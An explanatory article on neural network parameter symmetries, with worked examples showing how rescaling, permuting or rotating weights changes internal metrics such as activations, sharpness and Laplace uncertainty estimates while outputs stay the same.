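# How a neural network's internal measurements can change while its outputs stay the same

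## Same function, different internals

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed from one input to the next. The input passes through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies, adds and applies a simple nonlinear operation. The intermediate values, called activations, depend on the input. The function a network computes is the map from inputs to outputs, so two networks that return the same output for every possible input compute the same function, even if their weights and activations differ.

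Much research on neural networks uses internal metrics, which are numbers calculated from a network's weights or activations rather than from its outputs alone. Examples are the length of an activation vector, the share of neurons whose activation is zero, and the score of a probe (a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property from the activations). An internal metric does not necessarily describe what the network does, because many settings of the weights give exactly the same function with different activations. The metric can therefore change a lot while the outputs stay the same.

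Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head compares a "query" vector at one position with "key" vectors at others, and uses the match to set how much of each position's "value" vector to bring over. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block) works on one position at a time, expanding the vector into a wider layer of hidden neurons, applying a nonlinear function to each neuron, and projecting the result back down. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a gated version as the modern standard. In this version, two expanding matrices run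 side by side and the block multiplies their results neuron by neuron. A normalization layer (LayerNorm or RMSNorm) usually sits before each attention or MLP block and rescales the vector to a standard size. A final matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token.

### One neuron, worked in full

None of that machinery is necessary to see the problem. One neuron will do. The ReLU function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take the network

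f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x).

A network with one hidden ReLU unit, no biases, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 computes f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x). Doubling a number before the ReLU gives the same result as doubling it afterwards, so f(x) = 6·ReLU(x). At x = 1, the hidden unit's activation is 2 and the network's output is 6.

Changing the weights from (2, 3) to (0.2, 30) divides the activation by 10 at every x but leaves the output unchanged. At x = 1, for example, the activation falls from 2 to 0.2 and the output is still 6. More generally, multiplying the incoming weight by any positive number c and dividing the outgoing weight by c leaves the output unchanged, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) and the two factors cancel.

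| Incoming weight w | Outgoing weight a | Activation at x = 1 | Output at x = 1 | w² + a² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 0.2 | 6 | 900.04 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 400.09 |
| √6 ≈ 2.449 | √6 ≈ 2.449 | 2.449 | 6 | 12 |

The last column is the sum of squared weights, a common measure of a network's size and a common training penalty. It rises from 13 to 900.04 with no change in the function. It cannot fall without limit, though. A line of algebra gives

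w² + a² = 2wa + (w − a)².

The product wa is 6 in every row, so the first term is always 12. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the two weights are equal. The lowest possible value without changing the function is therefore 12, at (√6, √6).

In a ReLU network, you can multiply any neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor without changing the network's output. Each neuron can have a different factor. In *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, Terin (2026) trained a small network with 20 hidden neurons, then rescaled all of them by random positive factors 200 times. The average change in the output never exceeded about 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error.

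### Orbits, invariants and canonical coordinates

The step from (2, 3) to (0.2, 30) is a function-preserving change, meaning that it changes the weights but leaves the network's output the same for every input. Other names are parameter symmetry and gauge transformation, a term borrowed from physics. The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all weight settings that a given family of such changes can reach from it. For the neuron above, the orbit under rescaling is the curve of all positive pairs (w, a) with wa = 6.

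An invariant is a quantity with the same value everywhere on the orbit. The product wa is invariant, but the activation, the ratio w/a and the sum of squares are not. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) concludes that a quantity that changes under an exact function-preserving change is a property of the particular weights chosen from the orbit, not of the learned function.

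Invariance is relative to a family of changes. Suppose the neuron splits into two copies, each with incoming weight 2, and with outgoing weights 1 and 2. The function is the same, but the copies' products of incoming and outgoing weight are 2 and 4, and only their total is still 6. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) work out which totals stay the same under all the changes they consider for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The 12 above is the simplest case of their formula for the smallest squared weight norm.

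We can make a non-invariant number reproducible by agreeing on canonical coordinates, where a rule picks one representative of each orbit. Terin's rule, balance, makes the incoming and outgoing weights equally large, which puts the example at (√6, √6). Another reasonable rule gives every incoming weight unit size, which puts it at (1, 6). The activation at x = 1 is 2.449 under the first rule and 1 under the second, and the sum of squares is 12 under the first and 37 under the second. So canonical coordinates make two networks comparable, but the number still depends partly on the rule.

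An orbit also need not contain every weight setting that computes the function. In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), Zhao, Walters and Yu give the example of a single neuron, ReLU(ax + b). It outputs zero for every x both when (a, b) = (0, 0) and when (a, b) = (0, −1), but no rescaling turns one setting into the other. For tanh networks, mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, the known symmetries connect all the weight settings that compute the same function. In ReLU networks, some weight settings have additional, "hidden" symmetries. Showing that a metric is constant along the known orbits is therefore good evidence, but not always proof, that it depends only on the function.

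### Reordering the neurons

Permutation, the other elementary function-preserving change, reorders the neurons in a hidden layer without rescaling them. These neurons have no natural order, because the next layer adds up their contributions and a sum is the same in any order. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, therefore leaves the function unchanged.

In matrix form, write a two-layer network as W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is the nonlinearity, and let P be a matrix that reorders the hidden neurons. Replace W₁ by PW₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ. The new network computes

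W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

The first equality is the key step, as Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*. It holds because σ acts on each neuron separately, so reordering the neurons before applying σ gives the same result as reordering them afterwards. Any other transformation that passes through the nonlinearity in this way also yields a symmetry, such as positive scaling for ReLU or flipping a neuron's sign for tanh.

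A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, and the counts get silly quickly. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number of equivalent orderings at about 10^3,498 for an MLP with three layers of 512 neurons and 10^55,109 for the image classifier ResNet50, against perhaps 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. Transformers have the same freedom in many separate places. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, find 301 sets of coordinates that one can shuffle independently: the residual stream, two sets in each of the 144 attention heads, and the hidden layer of each of the 12 MLPs. (Transformers also allow continuous changes, such as rotations of the residual stream.)

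Permuting neurons preserves many metrics that rescaling changes. For example, the activations of f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−x) at x = 1 are (2, 0), and swapping the two neurons makes them (0, 2). The vector's length, sum and number of zeros stay the same, but a probe that reads only the first neuron returns 0 instead of 2. The claim "neuron 1 detects positive inputs" therefore holds only for the original ordering.

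### What is exact, what is accidental, what is merely close

Rescaling a ReLU neuron or permuting a layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged for all weights and inputs. These changes follow from the architecture, so they can be derived on paper and applied to any model of that type. The term "exact symmetry" is best reserved for such changes, because other changes that look similar preserve the outputs less reliably.

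A degeneracy is a freedom that exists only at particular weights or on particular data. Dead neurons are the standard example. Suppose a network contains the neuron ReLU(x − 10) and every input in the dataset lies between 0 and 5. The neuron outputs 0 on all of this data, so changing its outgoing weight from 1 to 1,000,000 would change the sum of squared weights but none of the network's outputs on the dataset. At x = 12 the neuron outputs 2, so the two versions of the network would give different outputs. How much freedom dead neurons provide depends on the model. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports consistently few of them in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral language models, and conjectures that this is because these models use SiLU, a smoother activation function that does not cut off to exactly zero as ReLU does.

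Duplicate neurons also let a network's weights change without affecting its output. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so outgoing weights of 1 and 2 give the same output as 103 and −100 for every input. If the incoming weights differ even slightly, this swap generally changes the output. Theiss and colleagues count duplicates as symmetries, but put them in a separate class that requires redundant neurons. That class also includes neurons whose outgoing weights cancel to zero.

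Activations can also change in directions that do not affect any later layer. If everything downstream uses only the sum of two coordinates, the activations (1, 1) and (51, −49) have identical effects, although the length of the vector goes from about 1.4 to about 71. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) treats this as one of several degeneracies that appear only when one runs data through the network. Another arises when some activations are always a fixed combination of others. If the third neuron equals the sum of the first two on every data point, one can subtract an amount from the third neuron's outgoing weight and add the same amount to each of the other two without changing any output on those data. The paper also lists ReLU neurons that fire on exactly the same inputs, since the group behaves like a linear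 layer on those inputs. One has to look for these degeneracies in each trained network, and checking that outputs agree on a dataset cannot distinguish a degeneracy that depends on the data from an exact symmetry.

A model before and after compression, or two training runs of the same model, may be only approximately equivalent, behaving almost alike without computing the same function. If the example's weights change to (0.2, 30.1), the output at x = 1 is 6.02. The output has changed by a third of a percent and the activation by a factor of ten. Anyone comparing the two activations has to work out how much of the difference comes from the change in the function and how much from rescaling that leaves the function the same.

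Two networks can be equally accurate without having similar outputs, since they can make the same number of mistakes on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the behavioral loss, which is the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs over a dataset. They call the choice of how small this loss must be an open problem. For models trained several times from different random starts, they suggest using the typical variation between runs as the threshold.

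### What the numbers are for

Internal metrics matter most when a regularizer, a reward or a monitor depends on them. A regularizer is a penalty that a developer adds to the training loss and differentiates along with it. For example, Cetin and colleagues penalize the average absolute size of MLP activations, which drives over 99% of them to zero with little loss in performance. An internals-based reward is a reinforcement learning reward computed from activations, usually without differentiating through them. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use probe scores to reward a language model for retracting or correcting its factual errors. A monitor uses a measurement to flag behavior, not to train the network. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks when the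 score passes a fixed threshold.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) notes that standard compression tools routinely rescale or rotate a model's internals, and that ordinary training also leaves some imbalance. The imbalance is mild in the eight public models Kim checked, where factors between 0.837 and 1.077 would even out the paired matrices. But large changes of coordinates can do serious harm when later decisions rely on internal measurements. Kim rescaled a text classifier without changing any of its predictions, and used the size of the gradients to choose 22 attention heads to delete, once before the rescaling and once after. The two lists differed in four heads. In the worst of 14 such tests, one pruned model scored 94.84% and the other 50.92%, about what guessing would get on a two-way task. Kim calls this "a failure of identifiability, not of measurement precision".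 More data or a finer instrument would not have helped, because a model's function does not determine the size of its gradients.

The question to ask of any internal metric is how much of its value comes from the function and how much from the choice of coordinates. For the sum of squares in the one-neuron example, exactly 12 of the 900.04 comes from the function, because no rescaling can bring the sum below 12. The other 888.04 comes from the coordinates. The activation at x = 1 has no such minimum, since rescaling can make it any positive number. The function does determine that the neuron is on for positive inputs and off for negative ones, and that its activation at x = 2 is twice its activation at x = 1.

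## Rescaling neurons, and the dispute over flat minima

The rescaling from the one-neuron example works for every hidden neuron in a deep ReLU network, each with its own positive factor α. When there are several hidden layers, most weights connect two hidden neurons, so both neurons' factors apply. If neuron j feeds neuron i, the weight between them is multiplied by αᵢ/αⱼ. Dividing by αⱼ cancels the change in neuron j's activation, and multiplying by αᵢ rescales neuron i's activation.

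Suppose a chain of two hidden neurons has weights 2, 3 and 5 from input to output. Rescaling the neurons by factors of 10 and 0.1 changes the weights to 20, 0.03 and 50. The first activation grows tenfold and the second shrinks tenfold, but the product of the three weights is still 30. In any ReLU network, this kind of rescaling does not change the product of the weights along a path from an input to an output, just as it did not change wa = 6 for one neuron.

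### Which activation functions allow it

The cancellation requires a function σ with σ(cz) = cᵖσ(z) for every positive c and some fixed power p. Zhao and colleagues list ReLU, leaky ReLU (which gives negative inputs a small slope instead of zero) and monomials such as z². If p is not 1, the outgoing weights must be divided by cᵖ rather than c, as *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) sets out. With a squared ReLU, for example, tripling the incoming weights means dividing the outgoing ones by nine. Tanh levels off at 1, so no change to the outgoing weights can undo a rescaling of the incoming ones.

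Scaling is only approximate for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, and for SiLU. GELU computes z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Multiplying the input by α and dividing the output by α gives z·Φ(αz), which is a different function. At z = 1, the original value is 0.841, and α = 2 changes it to 0.977. The error is small when z is far from zero. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) treats the scaling as approximately valid for GELU, which is reasonable when α is close to 1 but not when it is much larger.

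Neurons in a gated MLP can be rescaled without changing the block's output at all, even when the MLP uses SiLU. Each hidden neuron computes SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where g and u are its two incoming weight vectors, and the block multiplies the result by outgoing weights d. The u branch has no nonlinearity, so multiplying u by any nonzero c and dividing d by c leaves the output the same. For example, if SiLU(g·x) is 0.5 and u·x is 4, the hidden activation is 2. Rescaling with c = 0.01 reduces the activation to 0.02 without changing the output.

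### What moves

A neuron's activation size changes in proportion to the rescaling factor. The weight norm also changes, but it has a minimum over all the rescalings that leave the function unchanged. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* reports a test on a small classifier of clothing images in which each neuron was rescaled by a random factor, typically between about 0.4 and 2.7. The squared weight norm averaged 2,769 over 20 such rescalings, compared with 134 for the balanced version of the same function.

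The distance between two networks' weights is also an unreliable guide to how similar their outputs are. The one-neuron networks (2, 3) and (0.2, 30) compute the same function, though they are 27.1 apart. The network (0, 0) is only 3.6 away from (2, 3), but it outputs zero for every input.

Pruning tools use magnitude-based importance scores to decide which weights to delete, on the assumption that small weights matter little. In f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−x), the weights smallest in magnitude are −1 and 1, both in the second neuron. Changing the first neuron's incoming and outgoing weights from (2, 3) to (0.2, 30) leaves f unchanged but makes 0.2 the smallest weight. Setting that weight to zero removes the first neuron's contribution, and the output at x = 1 drops from 6 to 0. A score that multiplies incoming by outgoing magnitude is 6 for the first neuron and 1 for the second under any such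 rescaling.

When rescaling multiplies a weight by α, it divides the loss's gradient with respect to that weight by α. Kim's lists of attention heads to delete relied on gradient size, so rescaling could have changed them. Rescaling does not change the product of a weight and its gradient, since (αw)(g/α) = wg.

### Why curvature can be as large as one likes

Researchers have argued about scaling most in connection with sharpness, an internal metric of how fast the training loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum. Sharpness interests them because of its possible link to generalization, meaning how well a network does on data it has not trained on. If the loss surface for new data is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss surface, a network in a wide, flat valley should still have a low loss, while a network in a narrow one may not.

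Rescaling changes this measurement in the one-neuron example. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with target 6, and the loss is ½(wa − 6)². Every positive pair with wa = 6 has zero loss. The second derivative of the loss is a² with respect to w and w² with respect to a.

| w | a | Curvature in w | Curvature in a | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 900 | 0.04 | 900.04 |
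| 2.449 | 2.449 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

In this example the total curvature equals the sum of squared weights, so it also has an orbit minimum of 12 and no maximum.

The general rule follows from the chain rule. Let θ₁ be the weights into a hidden layer and θ₂ the weights out of it. Scaling leaves the loss unchanged, so

L(θ₁, θ₂) = L(αθ₁, θ₂/α).

At the rescaled point, the gradient is 1/α times the old one for θ₁ and α times the old one for θ₂. The second derivatives within θ₁ are multiplied by 1/α² and those within θ₂ by α², while the mixed derivatives between θ₁ and θ₂ do not change. If a minimum has any curvature, at least one weight has a positive second derivative. If that weight belongs to θ₁ and its second derivative is γ, shrinking α makes γ/α² arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes.

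Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this argument against three definitions of flatness then in use. For curvature, they proved that every minimum with nonzero curvature has equivalent minima that are arbitrarily sharp, and that in deeper networks many directions can become sharp at once. Another definition used the largest loss within a fixed distance ε of the minimum. They shrank the first layer until its norm was ε, so that setting the layer to zero stayed within that distance. The largest loss is then at least that of a network that ignores its input. In the example, the loss within 0.2 of (2, 3) is at most 0.27, but within 0.2 of (0.2, 30) it reaches 18.

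The third definition measured the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays low. This volume is infinite for every minimum with nonzero weights, because the region extends along the whole orbit, so it cannot rank networks.

### What the 2017 result left standing

Dinh and colleagues refuted the claim that flatness, as people then measured it, explains generalization. For any network that generalizes well, there is another that generalizes exactly as well and is as sharp as one likes. They did not dispute that, among the minima that ordinary training finds, those that generalize well tend to be flatter. They also found no similar failure for plain ReLU networks when sharpness is measured by searching only a random subset of directions.

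Defenders of flatness relied on that observation. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls such counterexamples pathological and cites a large comparison by Jiang and colleagues, in which sharpness measures were among the best predictors out of more than 40 candidates. It also cites the success of training methods that seek flat minima. Both sides can be right, because networks from similar training runs may have similar scales, and then raw sharpness can carry information about the function. That correlation can't be relied on once an optimizer or a compression tool changes the scales.

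Considering sharpness and weight norm together is a partial remedy. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) does this with PAC-Bayes bounds, which are mathematical limits on the error on new data, and argues that simple rescalings that reduce one quantity often increase the other. This makes the pair more robust to rescaling than either quantity alone, but not invariant. In the one-neuron example, the two quantities rise and fall together, so rescaling can still reduce both.

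### Taking the scale out of sharpness

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures steps relative to the size of each weight. A 10% step moves a weight of 0.2 by 0.02 and a weight of 30 by 3. Its worst-case form is the largest value of

L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ/|w|‖ ≤ ρ,

where the division is entry by entry and ρ is the size of the relative step. Andriushchenko and colleagues give a short proof that it is invariant. Rescaling turns each weight w into cw and each permitted step δ into cδ. The new endpoint, c(w + δ), computes the same function as w + δ did, so every loss in the comparison is the same as before. In the example, the average-case version multiplies each curvature by the square of its weight, and the total is 36 + 36 = 72 in every row of the table.

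Another repair is to use the lowest sharpness anywhere on the orbit. Truong, Pham and colleagues prove in *Sharpness-Aware Teleportation on Riemannian Manifolds* that this value is invariant, since every starting point on an orbit leads to the same minimum. For the single neuron, the minimum is 12.

These two invariants can rank two networks' sharpness in opposite orders. Consider a network with two inputs and no nonlinearity that outputs u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂. Its function depends only on the products β₁ = u₁v₁ and β₂ = u₂v₂. With suitably standardized data, the orbit minimum of the total curvature is 2(|β₁| + |β₂|), and the total adaptive sharpness is 2(β₁² + β₂²). The orbit minimum is 12 for β = (3, 3) and 10 for β = (5, 0), so it ranks (3, 3) as sharper. The total adaptive sharpness is 36 for (3, 3) and 50 for (5, 0), which reverses the ranking. Requiring invariance removes the arbitrary part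 of a measurement, but researchers still have to choose which property of the function to measure.

Andriushchenko and colleagues similarly conclude from this type of network that no sharpness measure predicts generalization for every kind of data. With one choice of step sizes, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the |β| values, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest of them. The sum is a good guide to generalization when the true relationship uses only a few inputs, while the largest value is a better guide when it uses many inputs about equally.

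### Does corrected sharpness predict generalization?

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on a wide range of models. They compared sharpness with test error using the Kendall rank correlation, which is +1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models, −1 when they disagree on every pair, and near 0 when they are unrelated. If flat minima generalize better, the correlation should be positive.

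Sharpness mostly did not track test error. Among 56 image transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was near zero or negative. Among 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, it never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where errors ranged from 45% to 95%. On the small image dataset CIFAR-10, sharpness tracked test error well among convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation. Across all the convolutional networks, regardless of augmentation, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the measurement standardized the size of the outputs. Sharpness followed the learning rate more closely than it followed test error, and a high learning rate helps in some settings and hurts in others.

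da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, suspected that adaptive sharpness failed on transformers because it corrects too few symmetries. It handles separate factors for separate weights, but attention allows changes by whole matrices. Their "geodesic sharpness" treats each orbit as a single point. For one neuron, this means considering only steps that change w and a by the same percentage, because raising one and lowering the other by the same percentage is a move along the orbit. The method measures the length of a step with a ruler that gives the same answer everywhere on an orbit, and it follows curved shortest paths instead of straight lines. For attention layers it approximates those paths.

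The table gives their correlations between sharpness and the generalization gap, which is the difference between test and training error. For the diagonal networks, which are larger versions of the two-input example, the gap is the test loss. They measured sharpness in two ways.

| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness (two rulers) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83, −0.86 |
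| 72 image transformers, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71, −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models, language inference | 0.06 | 0.28, 0.38 |

Removing more of the symmetry strengthened every correlation, which is good evidence that the arbitrary coordinates had been obscuring a relationship between sharpness and generalization. But sharper models generalized better on ImageNet, while flatter models did on the language task. The language result is also the weakest, since with 35 models chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.12 in either direction. da Silva and colleagues say that this change of sign limits the measure's use as a predictor until someone explains it. A developer who wanted to reward flatness would have to know in advance whether flatter models generalize better on the task.

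In diagonal networks, the correlation depends heavily on the definition of sharpness. Da Silva and colleagues found a correlation of −0.68 with a worst-case adaptive measure, while Andriushchenko and colleagues, in a nearly identical experiment, found about +0.8 with an average-case one. Both measures are invariant under scaling.

In *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, Miyagawa (2026) approaches the question through theorems, defining quotient flatness as the total curvature of the loss when each orbit is treated as one point. Despite the name, a small value means a flat minimum. For a network that fits its training data exactly under squared loss, quotient flatness equals the average squared length of the output's gradient over the training examples, again measured across orbits.

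The argument has three steps. First, if stochastic gradient descent is stable near a solution, meaning that a training step does not on average enlarge small deviations from it, the quotient flatness is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η the learning rate. With B = 5 and η = 0.1, the limit is 100. Second, a low quotient flatness limits how strongly the output responds to small changes in the training inputs. Third, this low sensitivity limits the error on new data if the training examples cover the data distribution well enough.

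Miyagawa checked the 2B/η limit on a ReLU network with 10 hidden neurons and 25 training examples, and it held in all 11 stable settings. This confirms the first step but does not test whether flatter networks make fewer errors. The theorems give conditions under which a symmetry-corrected measure of flatness guarantees an upper limit on error on new data. They do not conflict with the negative correlations on ImageNet, because such a limit can hold for every model and still rank the models badly.

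### Error bars that depend on the scale

Curvature also enters estimates of a network's uncertainty. The Laplace approximation replaces the single trained weight setting with a bell curve of plausible settings around it. The curve is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply, and its covariance is

(C + λI)⁻¹,

where C is a matrix of curvatures, I is the identity matrix and λ, the prior precision, sets how strongly the method expects weights to be near zero. A common recipe picks the λ that maximizes the marginal likelihood, an estimate of how well the model explains the training data when one averages over the plausible weights.

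Rescaling changes C by the factors 1/α² and α², but λI treats all weights alike, so the two parts of the sum no longer change together. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* works out the consequence for a single neuron. With one training example at x = 1 and noise of variance 1, the recipe selects

λ = (−q + √(q² + 4))/2, where q = w² + a².

This gives about 0.076 at (2, 3) and 0.0011 at (0.2, 30), for the same function and the same data.

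In the clothing-image classifier, the selected λ varied by a factor of 4.14 across the 20 rescalings. The network's outputs agreed to within rounding error and accuracy hardly changed, but the probabilities that the Laplace method reported for a class differed by as much as 0.26. Rescaling can also reverse a choice between models. In a comparison of networks with 64 and 128 neurons per hidden layer on CIFAR-10, the marginal likelihood was higher for the narrower network in balanced coordinates. When the narrower network was rescaled strongly and the wider one only mildly, it was higher for the wider network in all 400 comparisons.

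The paper removes the variation across rescalings by moving each network to canonical coordinates before fitting the bell curve. One setting of the rule for choosing coordinates gives every neuron incoming weights of unit size, another gives unit outgoing weights, and intermediate settings balance the two. Any fixed setting removes the variation, but λ still depends on the setting, ranging from about 159 to 211 for the clothing classifier. The method uses the marginal likelihood to select the setting, and here it did not select the balanced version with the smallest norm.

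The arbitrary scale can cause problems even when no one rescales a network on purpose. For ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the standard method gave an average confidence of 53% when accuracy was 77%. Using canonical coordinates raised the confidence to 64% and left accuracy almost unchanged. On larger ResNet image classifiers, where the paper applied the method only to the last layer, the weights were already nearly balanced after training, and using canonical coordinates made little difference to the predictions.

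## Rotating the hidden space

Rescaling changes a network one neuron at a time. In a transformer, one can also rotate the whole residual stream, which mixes all its coordinates, and adjust the weights around it so that every input still produces exactly the same output. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved this for transformers that use RMSNorm, and several tools for compressing language models now rely on it.

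### The proof, step by step

Write the stream at one token position as a row vector x with d coordinates. A rotation multiplies x by an orthogonal matrix Q, which is a square matrix with QQᵀ = QᵀQ = I. (Reflections also satisfy this condition and work equally well.) Multiplying by Q keeps the length of every vector, because

‖xQ‖² = xQQᵀxᵀ = xxᵀ = ‖x‖².

RMSNorm divides x by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, the gain. Unequal gains would get in the way of a rotation, so they have to move first. If n(x) is x divided by its root mean square, g holds the gains and W is the next weight matrix, the network computes n(x)·diag(g)·W. Replacing W by diag(g)W and setting every gain to 1 gives the same result. The root mean square depends only on the length of x, which Q preserves, so

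n(xQ) = n(x)Q.

Now multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by Q on the right. These are the token embedding and the output matrix of each attention and MLP block, along with any output biases. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Qᵀ on the left. These are the input matrices of the blocks and the final matrix that scores the next token. The computation then runs as follows:

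1. The embedding starts the stream at xQ instead of x.
2. RMSNorm turns xQ into n(x)Q.
3. The block's input matrix gives n(x)Q·QᵀW = n(x)W, the same numbers as before.
4. The inside of the block therefore behaves as before, and its output matrix turns the old output F(x) into F(x)Q.
5. Adding this to the stream gives xQ + F(x)Q = (x + F(x))Q, which is the old stream, rotated.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for every block, and the final matrix cancels the last Q.

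*Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) points out that rotating the hidden space by Q leaves the outputs unchanged despite the nonlinearity inside a block. The input matrix cancels Q before the nonlinearity, and the output matrix reapplies it afterwards.

For example, let x = (8, 0, 0, 0) and let Q have the rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), all divided by 2. Then xQ = (4, 4, 4, 4). Suppose a neuron takes the normalized stream as input with weights (3, 1, 0, 0). Before the rotation, n(x) = (2, 0, 0, 0) and the neuron receives 6. After the rotation, the normalized stream is (1, 1, 1, 1), the weights become (2, 1, 2, 1), and the neuron still receives 6.

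### LayerNorm, and matrices that are not rotations

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which removes each vector's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). In the example, the rotated vector (4, 4, 4, 4) lies along that direction, so LayerNorm would turn it into zeros.

The solution is to subtract the mean earlier. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix M, so one can multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by M. Every vector added to the stream then has mean zero, so their sum does too. Since LayerNorm's mean subtraction now has no effect, RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm, and the rotation works as above. Ashkboos and colleagues convert LayerNorm models this way before rotating them.

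A plain linear readout allows many more changes than rotation. If a layer computes hW directly from an activation h, any invertible matrix D can be applied to h without changing the output, as long as W is replaced by D⁻¹W, because hD·D⁻¹W = hW. The matrices that read from and write to a transformer's residual stream allow this freedom, but the normalization between them does not, so *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) is only partly right to describe the whole stream as having it. Suppose D doubles the first coordinate. RMSNorm turns both (8, 0, 0, 0) and the doubled vector (16, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying by D⁻¹ afterwards then gives (1, 0, 0, 0), which is half the correct value. Leaving out D⁻¹ gives the correct result for this input but not for (8, 8, 0, 0), which becomes (1.79, 0.89, 0, 0) instead of (1.41, 1.41, 0, 0). Only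 rotations and reflections, with or without a common scaling factor, work for every input.

In *KroQuant*, Bouquet, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026) measured how much rotation affects common normalization layers. They rotated 32 random vectors with 64 coordinates each, normalized them and rotated them back. The table gives the largest difference between these results and those from normalizing the vectors directly.

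| Normalization | Largest deviation |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 0.0000017 |
| LayerNorm | 0.92 |
| BatchNorm | 1.3 |
| GroupNorm | 2.1 |
| AdaLN | 4.2 |
| AdaRMSNorm | 4.4 |

Normalized coordinates are typically about 1 in size, so every deviation is large except RMSNorm's, which is rounding error. AdaLN and AdaRMSNorm are variants used in image generators, and their gains change during generation. AdaRMSNorm fails even though it doesn't subtract the mean, because its gains differ between coordinates and changing gains can't be folded into fixed weights. The rotation theorem therefore covers most current language models but not these image generators, where a compression tool has to apply its rotation again at every step.

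### What a rotation moves

Rotation preserves dot products, since (xQ)(yQ)ᵀ = xyᵀ, so it also preserves distances and angles between stream vectors. It also preserves the sum of the squared entries of each weight matrix. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) uses this identity when searching for the rotation that makes a model easiest to compress. So once the gains are in the weights, rotation does not change the squared weight norm, which rescaling can change a great deal.

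Measurements that treat coordinates one by one do change.

| Measurement | (8, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 4, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 | 8 |
| Largest coordinate | 8 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute values | 8 | 16 |
| Coordinates equal to zero | 3 | 0 |

Rotating a vector preserves its length but can change the sum of its coordinates' absolute values, a common sparsity penalty. The sum can change by a factor of up to √d, which is 64 in a stream with d = 4,096 coordinates. The change is usually smaller in a real model because the same rotation applies to all its activation vectors. A probe that isn't rotated with the stream will also read the wrong coordinates.

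### Choosing coordinates to delete

Some compression tools provide a test of the theorem on large models. They first rotate a model, which does not change its function, and then delete parts of it or round its values. Only the second step changes the function, so any loss of accuracy comes from that step.

SliceGPT rotates the stream so that its coordinates follow the principal components of the activations, in order of decreasing size, and then deletes the last coordinates. When it removed 25% of the coordinates of Llama-2 70B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose only from 3.32 to 4.60. Ashkboos and colleagues had planned to compare SliceGPT with deleting the smallest-norm rows or columns of the weight matrices without rotating the stream, but perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions.

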